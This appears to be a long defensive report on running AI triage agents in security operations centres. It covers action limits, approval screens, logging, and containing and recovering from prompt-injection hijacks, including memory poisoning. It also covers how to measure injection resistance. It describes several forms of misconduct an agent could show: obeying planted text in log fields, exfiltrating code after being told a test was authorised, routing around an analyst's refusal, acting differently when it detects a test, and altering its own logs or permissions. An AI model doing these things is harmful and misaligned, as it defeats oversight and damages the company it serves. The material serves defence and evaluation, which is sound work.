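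| Delete a suspicious file | Restored only if a copy exists | One machine, and the evidence on it | Low once the machine is isolated | Approved by a person |
| Close an alert | Reopened in seconds, if anyone notices | One possible attack | Low | Approved by a person, until a trial supports more |
| Add a rule that silences alerts | Removed in seconds, if anyone notices | Every matching alert from then on | Low | Never |
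| Change public DNS records | Old answers can linger after a correction | All customers and staff | Low | Never |
| Wipe devices or send a script to many machines | Often impossible to undo | Up to every computer | Low | Never |
| Delete logs or change the agent's own permissions | Often impossible to undo | Every later investigation | None | Never |

Wiping devices belongs in the last group because of the attack on Stryker. The unnamed source quoted by TechRadar said the attackers erased almost 80,000 devices within hours, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attack had a material effect on the company's first-quarter earnings. A company that follows CISA's advice to have a second administrator approve such commands should make sure the agent's account can never be one of the two accounts involved.

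### What a 3% error rate does to 1,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. An agent catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

- Real alerts flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alerts flagged: 0.03 × 990 = 29.7

The agent flags about 39 alerts a day as malicious, but about 30 of them are harmless, so only 24% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct. This happens even though it judges 97% of harmless alerts correctly, because harmless alerts are far more common than malicious ones.

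If the agent isolates a machine after every flag, about 30 healthy machines go offline each day. If each mistake costs $300 in lost work and help-desk time, the total is about $8,900 a day. Automatic isolation then pays only if acting at once saves more than about $940 per real intrusion. The $20,000 saving assumed in Section 2 is well above that, but the saving is measured against waiting for a person, so it shrinks if an on-call analyst usually answers within five minutes. If one of the 30 machines is a payment server that costs $100,000 to isolate, the daily cost of mistakes rises to about $109,000, which is why servers have their own row in the table.

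The example policy in section 6 allowed three isolations an hour and ten a day. The hourly limit would seldom matter on an ordinary day, because 39 flags over 24 hours average fewer than two an hour. The daily limit would leave 29 flagged alerts for people to handle. If the agent acted on the first ten that arrived, about 7.6 of those would be false, the same proportion as without the limit. Mistakes would cost about $2,300 a day instead of $8,900, but about three-quarters of the real intrusions would have to wait for a person.

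Limits matter far more when something goes wrong. If a faulty detection rule flags 600 healthy laptops in an hour, an agent without limits isolates them all, at a cost of $180,000. With the limits, it isolates three in the first hour and ten over the whole day, which costs $3,000. Complaints from the first few employees also give the SOC a chance to find the faulty rule.

The company can get more from its ten isolations a day by reserving them for the kinds of alert the agent has usually judged correctly. Suppose ten of the 39 flagged alerts involve a file whose fingerprint matches known malware, and seven of those ten are real. Isolating only those ten machines stops seven intrusions immediately and takes three healthy laptops offline. The other 29 alerts include two or three real attacks, and a person can review each alert before deciding whether to isolate the machine.

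### Why closing and silencing alerts belong in the table

Closing an alert can do harm even though it changes nothing on the network. An employee whose laptop is taken offline by mistake will call the help desk, but nobody calls about an attack that the SOC has dismissed. Thurner and colleagues relate their interviewees' worries to this imbalance: an analyst can discard a false alarm after reviewing it, while a missed attack does far more harm. In the example above, the agent would close about 961 alerts a day, including one real attack every two days on average.

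Asking a person to approve all 961 closures would not help much. At one minute each, they would take 16 hours, and the reviewer would soon stop reading them. It is more practical for a person to approve closures by alert type, after a trial alongside the analysts like the one in section 2. In the trial, the analysts should give their verdicts before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first made people less likely to over-rely on an AI system's recommendation. Separate verdicts also make the agent's mistakes easier to count.

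Some providers already close alerts without a person. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that in its managed service, which has over 60,000 customers, autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases. That figure comes from the seller and measures workload rather than missed attacks. Several systems assess each case, and uncertain cases may go to senior analysts. Bugal advises customers to review completed investigations, especially in the first 90 to 180 days.

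A rule that silences alerts is more dangerous than closing a single alert because it also applies to future alerts. One SOC manager's model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft (section 2). To stop these false alarms, an agent might silence all alerts about large encrypted transfers at night. An intruder could then copy the customer database at 2 a.m. without raising an alert, so checking a sample of closed alerts would not reveal the theft. An engineer would write a narrower rule that covers only transfers from the backup server to the backup store. The agent can still suggest a silencing rule in a ticket.

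### Speed against approval

Slankamenac argues that requiring human approval for every step brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove. Detecting an intruder early helps little if the response then waits until someone is awake to approve it. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for letting defenders' AI detect and fix threats at machine speed. Attackers' use of agents strengthens the argument (section 2).

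Supporters of human approval reply that a fast mistake can do as much damage as the attack. Bugal says a person should be able to review, interrupt or redirect any automated response that could affect essential systems or disrupt users. Slankamenac does not want full autonomy either, and proposes that a company's leaders decide which processes can tolerate an immediate response, accepting that perhaps 1 or 2% of the actions will be mistakes.

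In the example above, 76% of the isolations were mistakes. To meet the 2% target while still catching 9.5 real attacks a day, the agent could isolate only one healthy machine every five days. It would have to flag about 0.02% of harmless alerts instead of 3%. A vendor's "false positive rate" usually means the share of harmless alerts flagged, so a rate of 2% would fall far short of Slankamenac's target.

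The choice is less stark when the agent can take a smaller step first. Bugal describes stopping a suspicious process from moving between systems, or a user from opening further sessions, while analysts investigate. If a payment server raises an alert, the agent could block its connections to other servers but leave customers' payments running. The company would have to confirm in advance that payments work without those connections.

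### How approval fails

People tire of approving an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user approved actions automatically because reviewing each one could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command without its effects. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust in the agent.

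Fewer prompts do not always lead to better decisions, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked about every action separately. Another set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Because an "ask" rule depends on the judgment of the person who answers, it is better to refuse outright any action that a company would never want.

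Approval also fails when the reviewer sees only the agent's account of events. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, although 75.3% felt confident they could spot risks from AI. IT and technical experts were often more susceptible, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, but the useful ones interrupted their work and were easy to check.

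The true details that agents added to the attacker's false diagnoses (section 4) make this problem worse. Pasquini and colleagues expect these details to help a harmful fix get past both a human reviewer and another model, though they did not test this on reviewers. In one of their attacks, a reviewer reading the log would have seen the trick, because the "username" in a failed request to follow another user was a sentence of advice about repairing the server. The agent's report, however, repeated the advice as the agent's own conclusion.

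Even an agent that nobody has hijacked can summarize an incident poorly. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced errors.

### Experiments on people who review AI advice

Few experiments have tested security staff directly. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 students with IT security backgrounds judge simulated alerts, each with an AI recommendation. Participants were right 65% of the time when the screen showed only how confident the AI was, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% with a panel showing what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional explanation. They worked fastest with the short written explanation,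 but some novices accepted its fluent prose uncritically. Each person judged only four alerts in each format, and no group worked without AI, so the study can't show whether the advice helped.

Experience may not protect reviewers from confident errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

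People can also distrust good advice. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with security recommendations when they thought an AI had written them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people identifying aircraft with AI advice. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and US military cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. If a SOC's analysts refuse justified isolations, it responds slowly while still paying for the agent. The most informative experiment for a SOC would compare junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a language model. Thurner and colleagues propose this for future work.

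### What an approval screen should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. In one, an agent was allowed to send only summary totals to an auditor, but it asked to send an ordinarily named file that it had built from the raw invoices.

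| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The gain from rearranging them could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden actions. Attacks make up far less than half of all requests in a SOC, so reviewers there may be less alert.

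For a request to isolate a payment server, a good screen would show:

- the exact command that the gateway will send, and the server it will reach
- which services and people depend on that server
- how to undo the isolation, and how long that takes
- the raw log entries behind the request, and which system recorded each one
- a clear mark on every field that an outsider could have written
- which searches the agent ran, which returned nothing and what it never checked

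Ordinary software should fill in all of this from the gateway's records and the log store. Hossain and colleagues' screen likewise used recorded events and never the agent's description of them. The reviewer can read the agent's explanation after making a first judgement. Refusing should take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra work.

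Reviewers need time to read such a screen, so it is practical only when the queue is short. At five minutes each, the 29 flagged alerts left in the earlier example would take about two and a half hours a day to review, while all 1,000 would take 83 hours.

An approval should cover only the command on the screen, and the gateway should ask again if any detail changes. If nobody answers, the software should page somebody else and never treat silence as consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the problem that an agent may respond to a refusal by trying to get the same result another way. If an analyst refuses to isolate the payment server, the agent might disable the account that the payment software runs under, which would also stop payments. The gateway should therefore hold the agent's other changes to that server, and to the accounts it depends on, until the analyst has finished with the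 alert.

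## Detecting, stopping and recovering from a hijacked agent

Limits and approvals reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do in a day, but the agent can keep working within them until somebody notices. A company needs a written procedure for responding to a hijacked agent, just as it needs one for a stolen administrator password. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) write in *When the Playbook Breaks* that very few security teams have a procedure for hijacked agents. Their example is a company that discovers an injection attack has been working against its live assistant for three weeks.

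### What to record

Investigators can reconstruct a hijack only if the software around the agent keeps a full record of every task:

- the alert or request that started it
- everything the model read, exactly as it received it
- each tool call with its arguments, and whether the gateway allowed it
- the model's answers, and anything it read from or wrote to long-term memory
- the agent's identity and the versions of the model and prompt
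- one task number that links all of these, including work passed to other agents

AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* warns that Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers run language models, does not log model inputs and outputs until the customer turns this on. The ordinary activity log shows that someone called a model, but not what the model read or answered. Running the agent again cannot replace the missing logs, because the same planted text may work in one session and fail in the next.

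A hijacked agent must also be unable to alter or delete its logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that software hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The gateway can write the logs instead, using a credential the agent never holds, to storage that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. AWS lists tampering with model logging among the signs of an attack, so any change to the logging settings should page someone.

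The six agencies warn that agent logs grow large and repetitive, but a SOC needs only modest storage if the software stores each tool result once. If each alert leads to an investigation with 40 results of 8 kilobytes each, 1,000 alerts a day produce 320 megabytes, or about 117 gigabytes a year. Privacy is the harder problem, and Meghnagi and colleagues advise restricting access to the records and limiting how long they are kept. That limit should be longer than the company usually takes to discover an attack.

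The records also contain the planted text, so an AI tool that summarises them for investigators will read it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry group, warns that attackers may target such tools and suggests running them in isolation.

### Signs of a hijack

SANS says an agent that behaves unexpectedly "closely resembles an insider threat". Like a dishonest employee, it has a valid login and permission for what it does. In a Mandiant test that Help Net Security describes, testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied confidential code to the testers' GitHub account. GitHub was an approved destination, so a check on the domain alone would not have flagged the copying.

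The useful signs come from comparing an action with the task that led to it, and each has innocent explanations:

| Sign | How software can check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The action affects a machine or account unrelated to the alert | Compare the target with the alert and with the records the agent found | The agent followed a real lead, as it did to the warehouse manager's account |
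| A value in the action comes from an attacker-controlled field | Look for the value in the labelled fields | The agent is blocking a malicious domain |
| The gateway refuses a call | Count refusals for each task | A missing rule, or a mistake by the model |
| The agent tries to change its logging or permissions | Page someone at every attempt | Almost none |
| The agent closes more alerts of one type, or searches less before closing them | Compare with the previous month | A new detection rule, or a change on the network |
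| Tool calls or costs rise suddenly | Set a limit for each task | A loop: one accounting agent made 15,000 calls in under an hour |

A value copied from text the attacker wrote suggests a hijack only in some actions. When the agent blocks a domain, the name nearly always comes from such text, so the copy isn't evidence of a hijack. A new DNS address, a scanning exemption or an email recipient should almost never come from there. A rule that alerts only on copied values in actions like these will produce far fewer false alarms than one that checks every call.

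A SOC can test whether the agent is wrongly closing alerts by adding a few recorded attacks to its queue each day and checking that it escalates them. This can reveal a problem that affects all of the agent's work, such as a planted instruction in its memory, but it will miss malicious text that affects only the alert containing it.

Detecting abnormal behaviour requires a record of normal behaviour. The SANS and AWS guidance, as summarised by Help Net Security, recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents run unwatched in the meantime. A company can reduce this risk by letting a new agent propose changes but not make them during its first month.

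### Stopping the agent

The same guidance calls for containment on four layers at once. Each step has gaps that the others partly cover:

| Layer | Step | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Revoke credentials and end sessions | Tokens that a service accepts until they expire; accounts or keys the agent created |
| Network | Block outgoing traffic | Commands to consoles inside the company's network |
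| Tools | Disable tools and freeze the agent's state | Requests waiting for approval, and jobs already scheduled |
| Data | Restrict access to data and log more | Data that has already left |

In the GhostJacking attack, revoking the agent's Cloudflare credential would stop further DNS changes but leave the false records in place. The gateway should also cancel every request waiting for approval. Otherwise an analyst may approve a command from the hijacked agent after it has been shut down.

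A company can revoke only the credentials it knows about. Saul, who runs AWS's customer incident response team, writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025) that responders' inventories often omit the service accounts, keys and tokens created for AI systems. Responders can use the credential list from section 6 if it also gives each credential's owner and the steps for revoking it.

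These steps work even before anyone has found the planted text, which is why *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends them. It also recommends making shared storage read-only and switching off automatic synchronisation, so that one agent cannot pass the problem to others.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends taking forensic copies before containment, while SANS and AWS guidance recommends immediate containment. Delaying containment is the greater risk when the agent can isolate a machine in seconds. If the gateway already writes its log to protected storage, the main evidence still at risk is whatever the running session holds. The software should therefore pause the session and then copy it, rather than shut it down.

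A hijacked agent should have no part in its own containment. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into an agent's working loop. Checks detect an incident, and the agent then uses its own tools to contain it and recover. Detection, remediation and prevention of repeat incidents each succeeded more than 90% of the time. This approach may suit an agent's ordinary mistakes, but after a hijack the model that obeyed the attacker would be carrying out the repair.

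### Who may give the order

Some stops should happen without waiting for a person. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a set threshold. An agent's attempt to change its own permissions is a good trigger. But an attacker could disable the agent by planting text that trips the breaker, so the company has to be able to manage without the agent for some time.

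For other stops, the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An engineer carries out the order, legal staff give advice, and communications staff are kept informed. This chain is slow at three in the morning. It is better to let any analyst on duty suspend the agent alone, and to require the incident commander and the responsible engineer to agree before it restarts, because a needless suspension creates a few hours of extra work, while a hijacked agent may do irreversible harm.

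Stopping an agent can also do harm. Saul has seen customers improvise and do more damage than the attacker, for instance because killing an agent left the systems that depended on it in a corrupt state. Someone might stop the agent after it has isolated ACC-PC-14 but before it has disabled the clerk's account, so the gateway should show the analyst every unfinished task for a person to complete. Saul advises working out in advance how each way of stopping an agent would harm the business and who has the authority to accept that harm.

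Sometimes it is enough to disconnect an agent from one system. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to do this within minutes without taking the whole application down. If the only problem is a faulty firewall tool, the agent can keep searching logs. But if planted text has changed the agent's conclusions, its reports are also unreliable, and operators should stop both the reading agent and the acting agent.

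### Working without the agent

Alerts keep arriving while the agent is stopped. Suppose 1,000 arrive each day, and six analysts each spend seven hours a day on triage and need five minutes per alert. They can handle 504 of them, about half, and have no time left to check the agent's earlier work.

Fixed playbooks have to keep isolating machines where the EDR finds known malware and closing the few kinds of false alarm that engineers understand well. People then work through the remaining alerts, starting with those from the most critical machines. A company that retires its playbooks when it deploys the agent loses this option.

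The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises. One could be a real shift without the agent, which would show whether the playbooks still run and whether newer analysts can triage on their own.

### Undoing the agent's changes

The list of changes to undo should come from the gateway's log, because the agent's report may be incomplete. For each change made after the first planted record, an engineer checks whether it was justified, whether anyone has since altered the same setting, and how to reverse it. Reconnecting every isolated machine automatically would be a mistake, because some may really be infected.

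Meghnagi and colleagues add that investigators should establish what the agent could have reached as well as what it did, including the documents it could open and the systems that relied on its output. The company should change any passwords the agent could read in the logs. It should also check anything another agent or a person did in response to a false ticket.

People should lead this work, because the 23 models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged only 31.8% on the part of their repair plans that covered the quality of investigation and response.

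The team should check detection rules separately, because a review of closed alerts will not show alerts that a silencing rule suppressed (section 7). An engineer may have approved a rule that the agent proposed based on a false finding. The team should withdraw every rule the agent proposed since the first planted record, then run the old rules over the logs from that period to find the missing alerts.

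### Instructions that persist in memory

Deleting the planted log entry may not end the hijack, because some agents keep a long-term memory that carries information from one session to the next. In a SOC, this memory might hold notes on which machines run nightly backups.

*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) shows how an attacker can use this. It comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. The researchers built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock with the model Nova Premier v1 and turned on the memory feature. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and Bedrock added the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions.

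A user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden instructions. The reply looked normal, but the instructions entered the summary. The page was no longer involved when the user returned days later to book a trip. The assistant made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the researchers' server without telling the user.

The researchers reported no success rate and had left Bedrock's optional safeguards off. Amazon's representatives told them that turning on the prompt-attack filter provides effective protection. Shah found that the filter did not inspect tool results (section 5), so that claim is worth testing on the agent's own tools. Each user in the demonstration had a separate memory, which limited the harm to one person. A SOC agent may well use one memory for all its work, in which case text planted in a single alert could influence how it handles every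 later one. Bedrock can keep memories for up to 365 days.

Besides memory, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists other places where a compromise can hide, including startup prompts, plugins, tool descriptions, stored summaries, search indexes and policy settings. Checking only the model would miss the most likely places. The paper recommends recording a fingerprint of each one and rebuilding anything that can be changed from a protected copy known to be good. Other agents must not synchronise their old memories into the rebuilt agent. The backups need an account that no agent can use, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

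For a SOC agent, the simplest option is to restore a copy of its memory saved before the first planted record, or to erase the memory if nobody can date that record. The agent may forget which machines run backups, but analysts can add that information again.

### Reviewing 4,000 closed alerts

Suppose planted text first reaches the agent at 09:00 on Monday, and an analyst finds it at 09:00 on Friday. The agent has closed 1,000 alerts a day, so 4,000 closures are in doubt. Rechecking them at five minutes each would take 333 hours, or about eight working days for all six analysts doing nothing else. Some attackers need less time than the recheck would take. The SANS Institute describes an attack by an AI agent that went from first reconnaissance to a full parallel attack in four days.

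The analysts should confirm when the hijacking began before they review any closures. They can search the raw logs for the planted text, reworded versions of it, other records from the same sender and unusually long values in the same field. If the earliest match dates from the previous Friday, they have 3,000 more closures to review.

The record of what the model read then allows software to sort the closures. Suppose the result is:

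| Closed alerts | Number | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|
| The model read planted text while handling the alert | 60 | 5 |
| The alert shares a machine, account or address with one of those 60 | 240 | 20 |
| The closure rested only on fields that outsiders can write | 500 | 42 |
| All others | 3,200 | 267 |

The analysts review the groups in that order, starting with critical machines in each. On the first day, they should also review a random sample of 60 alerts from the last group, because the result affects how much of that group they need to review. The first two groups and the sample take 30 of Friday's 42 analyst-hours, which leaves time for only about 144 new alerts.

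Suppose the analysts agree with all 60 closures in the sample. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.9%.

The sample makes it unlikely that the agent was dismissing attacks everywhere, but up to about 156 of the 3,200 closures could still be wrong. Raising the sample to 300 takes 25 hours and lowers that limit to about 1%, or 32 closures. Even then, if the attacker needed only five alerts closed, the sample would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. For a targeted attack, it is quicker to search all the company's logs for the addresses, accounts and file fingerprints found in the first 60 alerts.

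If the analysts find even one wrong closure in the small sample of 60, they should prepare to review all 3,200 alerts. At the error rates assumed in section 7, an agent that nobody has hijacked wrongly closes about one alert in 1,900, so the chance of finding a wrong closure among 60 is only about 3%. Finding one suggests that the hijack reached alerts without any known planted text, perhaps through the agent's memory or a record that the search missed, and the analysts should look for that route. If six of the 60 were wrong, the true rate of wrong closures for the group could be from about 4% to 20%.

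The sorting also fails if the planted text entered a shared memory on Monday, because every later task may have read it. All 4,000 closures then go in the first group, and the analysts have to rank them as they would new alerts.

A rebuilt agent can help analysts decide which alerts to review first by triaging all 4,000 again with the outsiders' text masked. Analysts can start with the alerts where its result differs from the earlier closure. The agent should not clear the remaining alerts, because a wrong closure may come from the model's own errors as well as from the planted text.

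### Returning the agent to service

Before the agent restarts, engineers should mask the field that carried the attacker's text and add a harmless imitation of the attack to the agent's tests. Meghnagi and colleagues also recommend rerunning the ordinary tests, since a change to the prompt or the model can affect unrelated tasks. For example, a new prompt that makes the agent suspicious of usernames might make it escalate every failed login.

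The Isle of Man's government cyber security centre, CSC, advises switching features back on gradually with stronger controls. For a SOC agent, that could mean a week of read-only searches, then proposals that analysts approve, and only later the narrow actions it used to take alone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises that organisations be able to review, halt and, where necessary, reverse an agent's actions. Engineers can test this during the read-only week by having the agent isolate a spare laptop under supervision and timing how long the team takes to stop the agent, revoke all its credentials and reconnect the laptop.

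## Judging whether an agent has been tested well enough

Buyers and auditors rarely watch an agent being tested. They usually receive a summary that gives the attack success rate and perhaps the number of attacks tried. They can't tell much from the rate without knowing how the agent was tested, because a rate of 0.5% could mean that the agent resists almost every attack or that the testers tried only weak ones.

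### The system under test

Test results should come from the system the company will run, because the same model can score very differently in different settings. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 working in a web browser. Attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time, but none succeeded across 129 scenarios once Anthropic switched on its "auto mode" safeguards, which check what the model reads for planted instructions and have a separate classifier review risky actions. A buyer can't rely on the second result if the SOC product calls the model without those safeguards.

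A single setting can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Cisco attacked 15 commercial models through their chat interfaces. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation from 88.3% to 43.5%. The attacker was the user, so these rates do not apply to text planted in logs.

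A test report should therefore list the model's exact version and settings, the agent's standing instructions, its tools and permissions, its log sources and any filters, so that readers can compare them with the live system. Testers should use the real tools, because a dummy EDR console that accepts every order teaches them nothing about the gateway's limits or the approval rules (section 7). They can let the agent use the real console without harming anyone by having it act on a few spare laptops and accounts.

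The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent may also behave differently when it can detect a test. Computers named TEST-01 to TEST-20 and a queue that contains only attacks would make the test obvious. Testers can use ordinary machine names and mix their alerts into a replayed day of the company's own alerts.

### What to plant and what to count

Testers should plant text in every field that the marker test has labelled as attacker-controlled (section 5), one field at a time, so that each failure can be traced to one field. They need several kinds of text, including the claims of authority and false diagnoses that worked best in the published experiments. With 40 fields, five kinds of text and three types of alert, there are 600 combinations. Testing each one five times takes 3,000 investigations, which would cost $3,000 at a dollar each. A simulated model would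 be cheaper, but the one in section 3 predicted the real model's behaviour badly.

Harmful commands are only part of what testers should look for. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish planted instructions from planted false data, which contains no order at all. Testers should therefore keep separate counts of how often the agent:

- closes an alert about a real attack
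- leaves the attack out of its report
- blames the wrong machine or account
- orders a harmful action, even if the gateway refuses it

Agents make some of these mistakes without an attacker's help, so testers also need to run each alert without planted text. Suppose the agent wrongly closes 4 of 100 real attacks in the ordinary runs and 12 of the same 100 with planted text. The text probably accounts for about eight of the 12. The other four are still missed attacks and belong in the report.

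### Measuring ordinary work at the same time

An agent can resist planted text very well by giving up whenever a record looks suspicious. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often an agent completed the user's task under attack. The tests ran Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, with planted text that imitated the markers separating the parts of a conversation.

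| Defence | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% |
| PromptGuard, a detector | 0.24% | 16.19% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% |
| PIPETTE, which trains the model to check each action against the user's task | 1.43% | 58.10% |

PromptGuard discards every tool result it flags, including any data the task needed, which is especially risky in a SOC (section 5). A buyer who looked only at successful attacks would miss this and choose PromptGuard.

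A high completion rate can also mislead, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. A version of Qwen3.6-27B (2026) trained with SecOPD, another defence, completed 92.5% of its tasks under one attack, but the attacker succeeded in 30% of them. The most useful single figure is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task and ignored the attacker. He and colleagues reward their agent for doing both during training.

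Testers should measure how well a SOC agent catches real attacks and clears false alarms when nobody is trying to hijack it, using the same settings as in the hijacking tests. Otherwise a vendor can report its hijacking results with a strict filter on and its triage results with the filter off.

### What a score of zero means

Suppose testers make 50 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate p could still be well above zero. The calculation used for the sample of closed alerts in section 8 shows how high it could be:

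(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 5.8%.

The 95% upper bound is 5.8%, which means that if the true rate were higher, a test of this size would find at least one success more than 95% of the time. For larger tests, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, the bound is about 2.3%.

Even a low rate adds up over repeated attempts, as section 4 showed. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 is

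1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The table combines the two calculations. The last column assumes that the true rate is at the upper bound.

| Attempts in the test, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that 500 real attempts succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Testers would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row to show that an attacker with 500 attempts has no more than about a 5% chance of succeeding. Few companies will run a test that large. A test of ordinary size can show that a product is bad or that one product is much better than another, but it can't justify giving an agent the power to do irreparable harm. The limits in section 6 work regardless of how often attacks succeed.

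### When attempts are not independent

Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Often they aren't independent, and assuming they are can cause errors in either direction.

Repeating the same text adds little information if the model gives the same answer each time. He and colleagues set their agents to choose the most likely next word at every step, which makes the answers nearly the same from run to run. Fifty runs of one text on such an agent provide little more information than one run, so the 5.8% bound doesn't apply.

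An average can also hide a serious weakness. A 1% success rate may mean that every attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance, or that one log field in a hundred lets the attack through every time. In the second case, 500 attempts through other fields will all fail, but an attacker who finds the vulnerable field needs only one attempt. Breaking results down by field and by type of text would reveal such a weakness.

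Real results show some dependence between attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested Opus 5 with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and The Space Lab reports a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% over 15. (GPT-5.6 Sol, another 2026 model, reached 20.0% over 15.) If the attempts were independent, the rate over 15 would have been about 3.0%, so attacks that failed on Opus 5 tended to fail again. A deployer can't tell from these figures what 500 attempts would achieve. The success rate would be 63% if attempts were independent, but it might stay close to 2% if only a few scenarios are weak.

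An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than either figure. The SOC might notice the early attempts and block the attacker, but a vendor that relies on this should show that its own test attacks raised an alert.

### More attacks found, weaker defence

Vendors like to quote the number of successful attacks their testers have found. In November 2026, He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology showed why that number can mislead. They studied purple-teaming, in which one team collects attacks that work on an agent and another uses them to train the agent to resist.

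Researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working attacks, while PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and produced 7,132. They trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. The worst of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

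Many of the attacks were probably rewordings of each other. Each tool is a language model that earns a reward for every attack that works, so once it finds a successful trick it tends to repeat it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool satisfied its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

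He and colleagues then built their own attack tool as part of PIPETTE. The tool sorts successful attacks by technique and gives an extra reward for a technique it has not seen. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the worst attack hijacked after the model trained on the attacks each tool had collected. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for finishing the task without obeying the attacker. In supervised training, it copied the actions it had taken when there was no attack.

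| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024), reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

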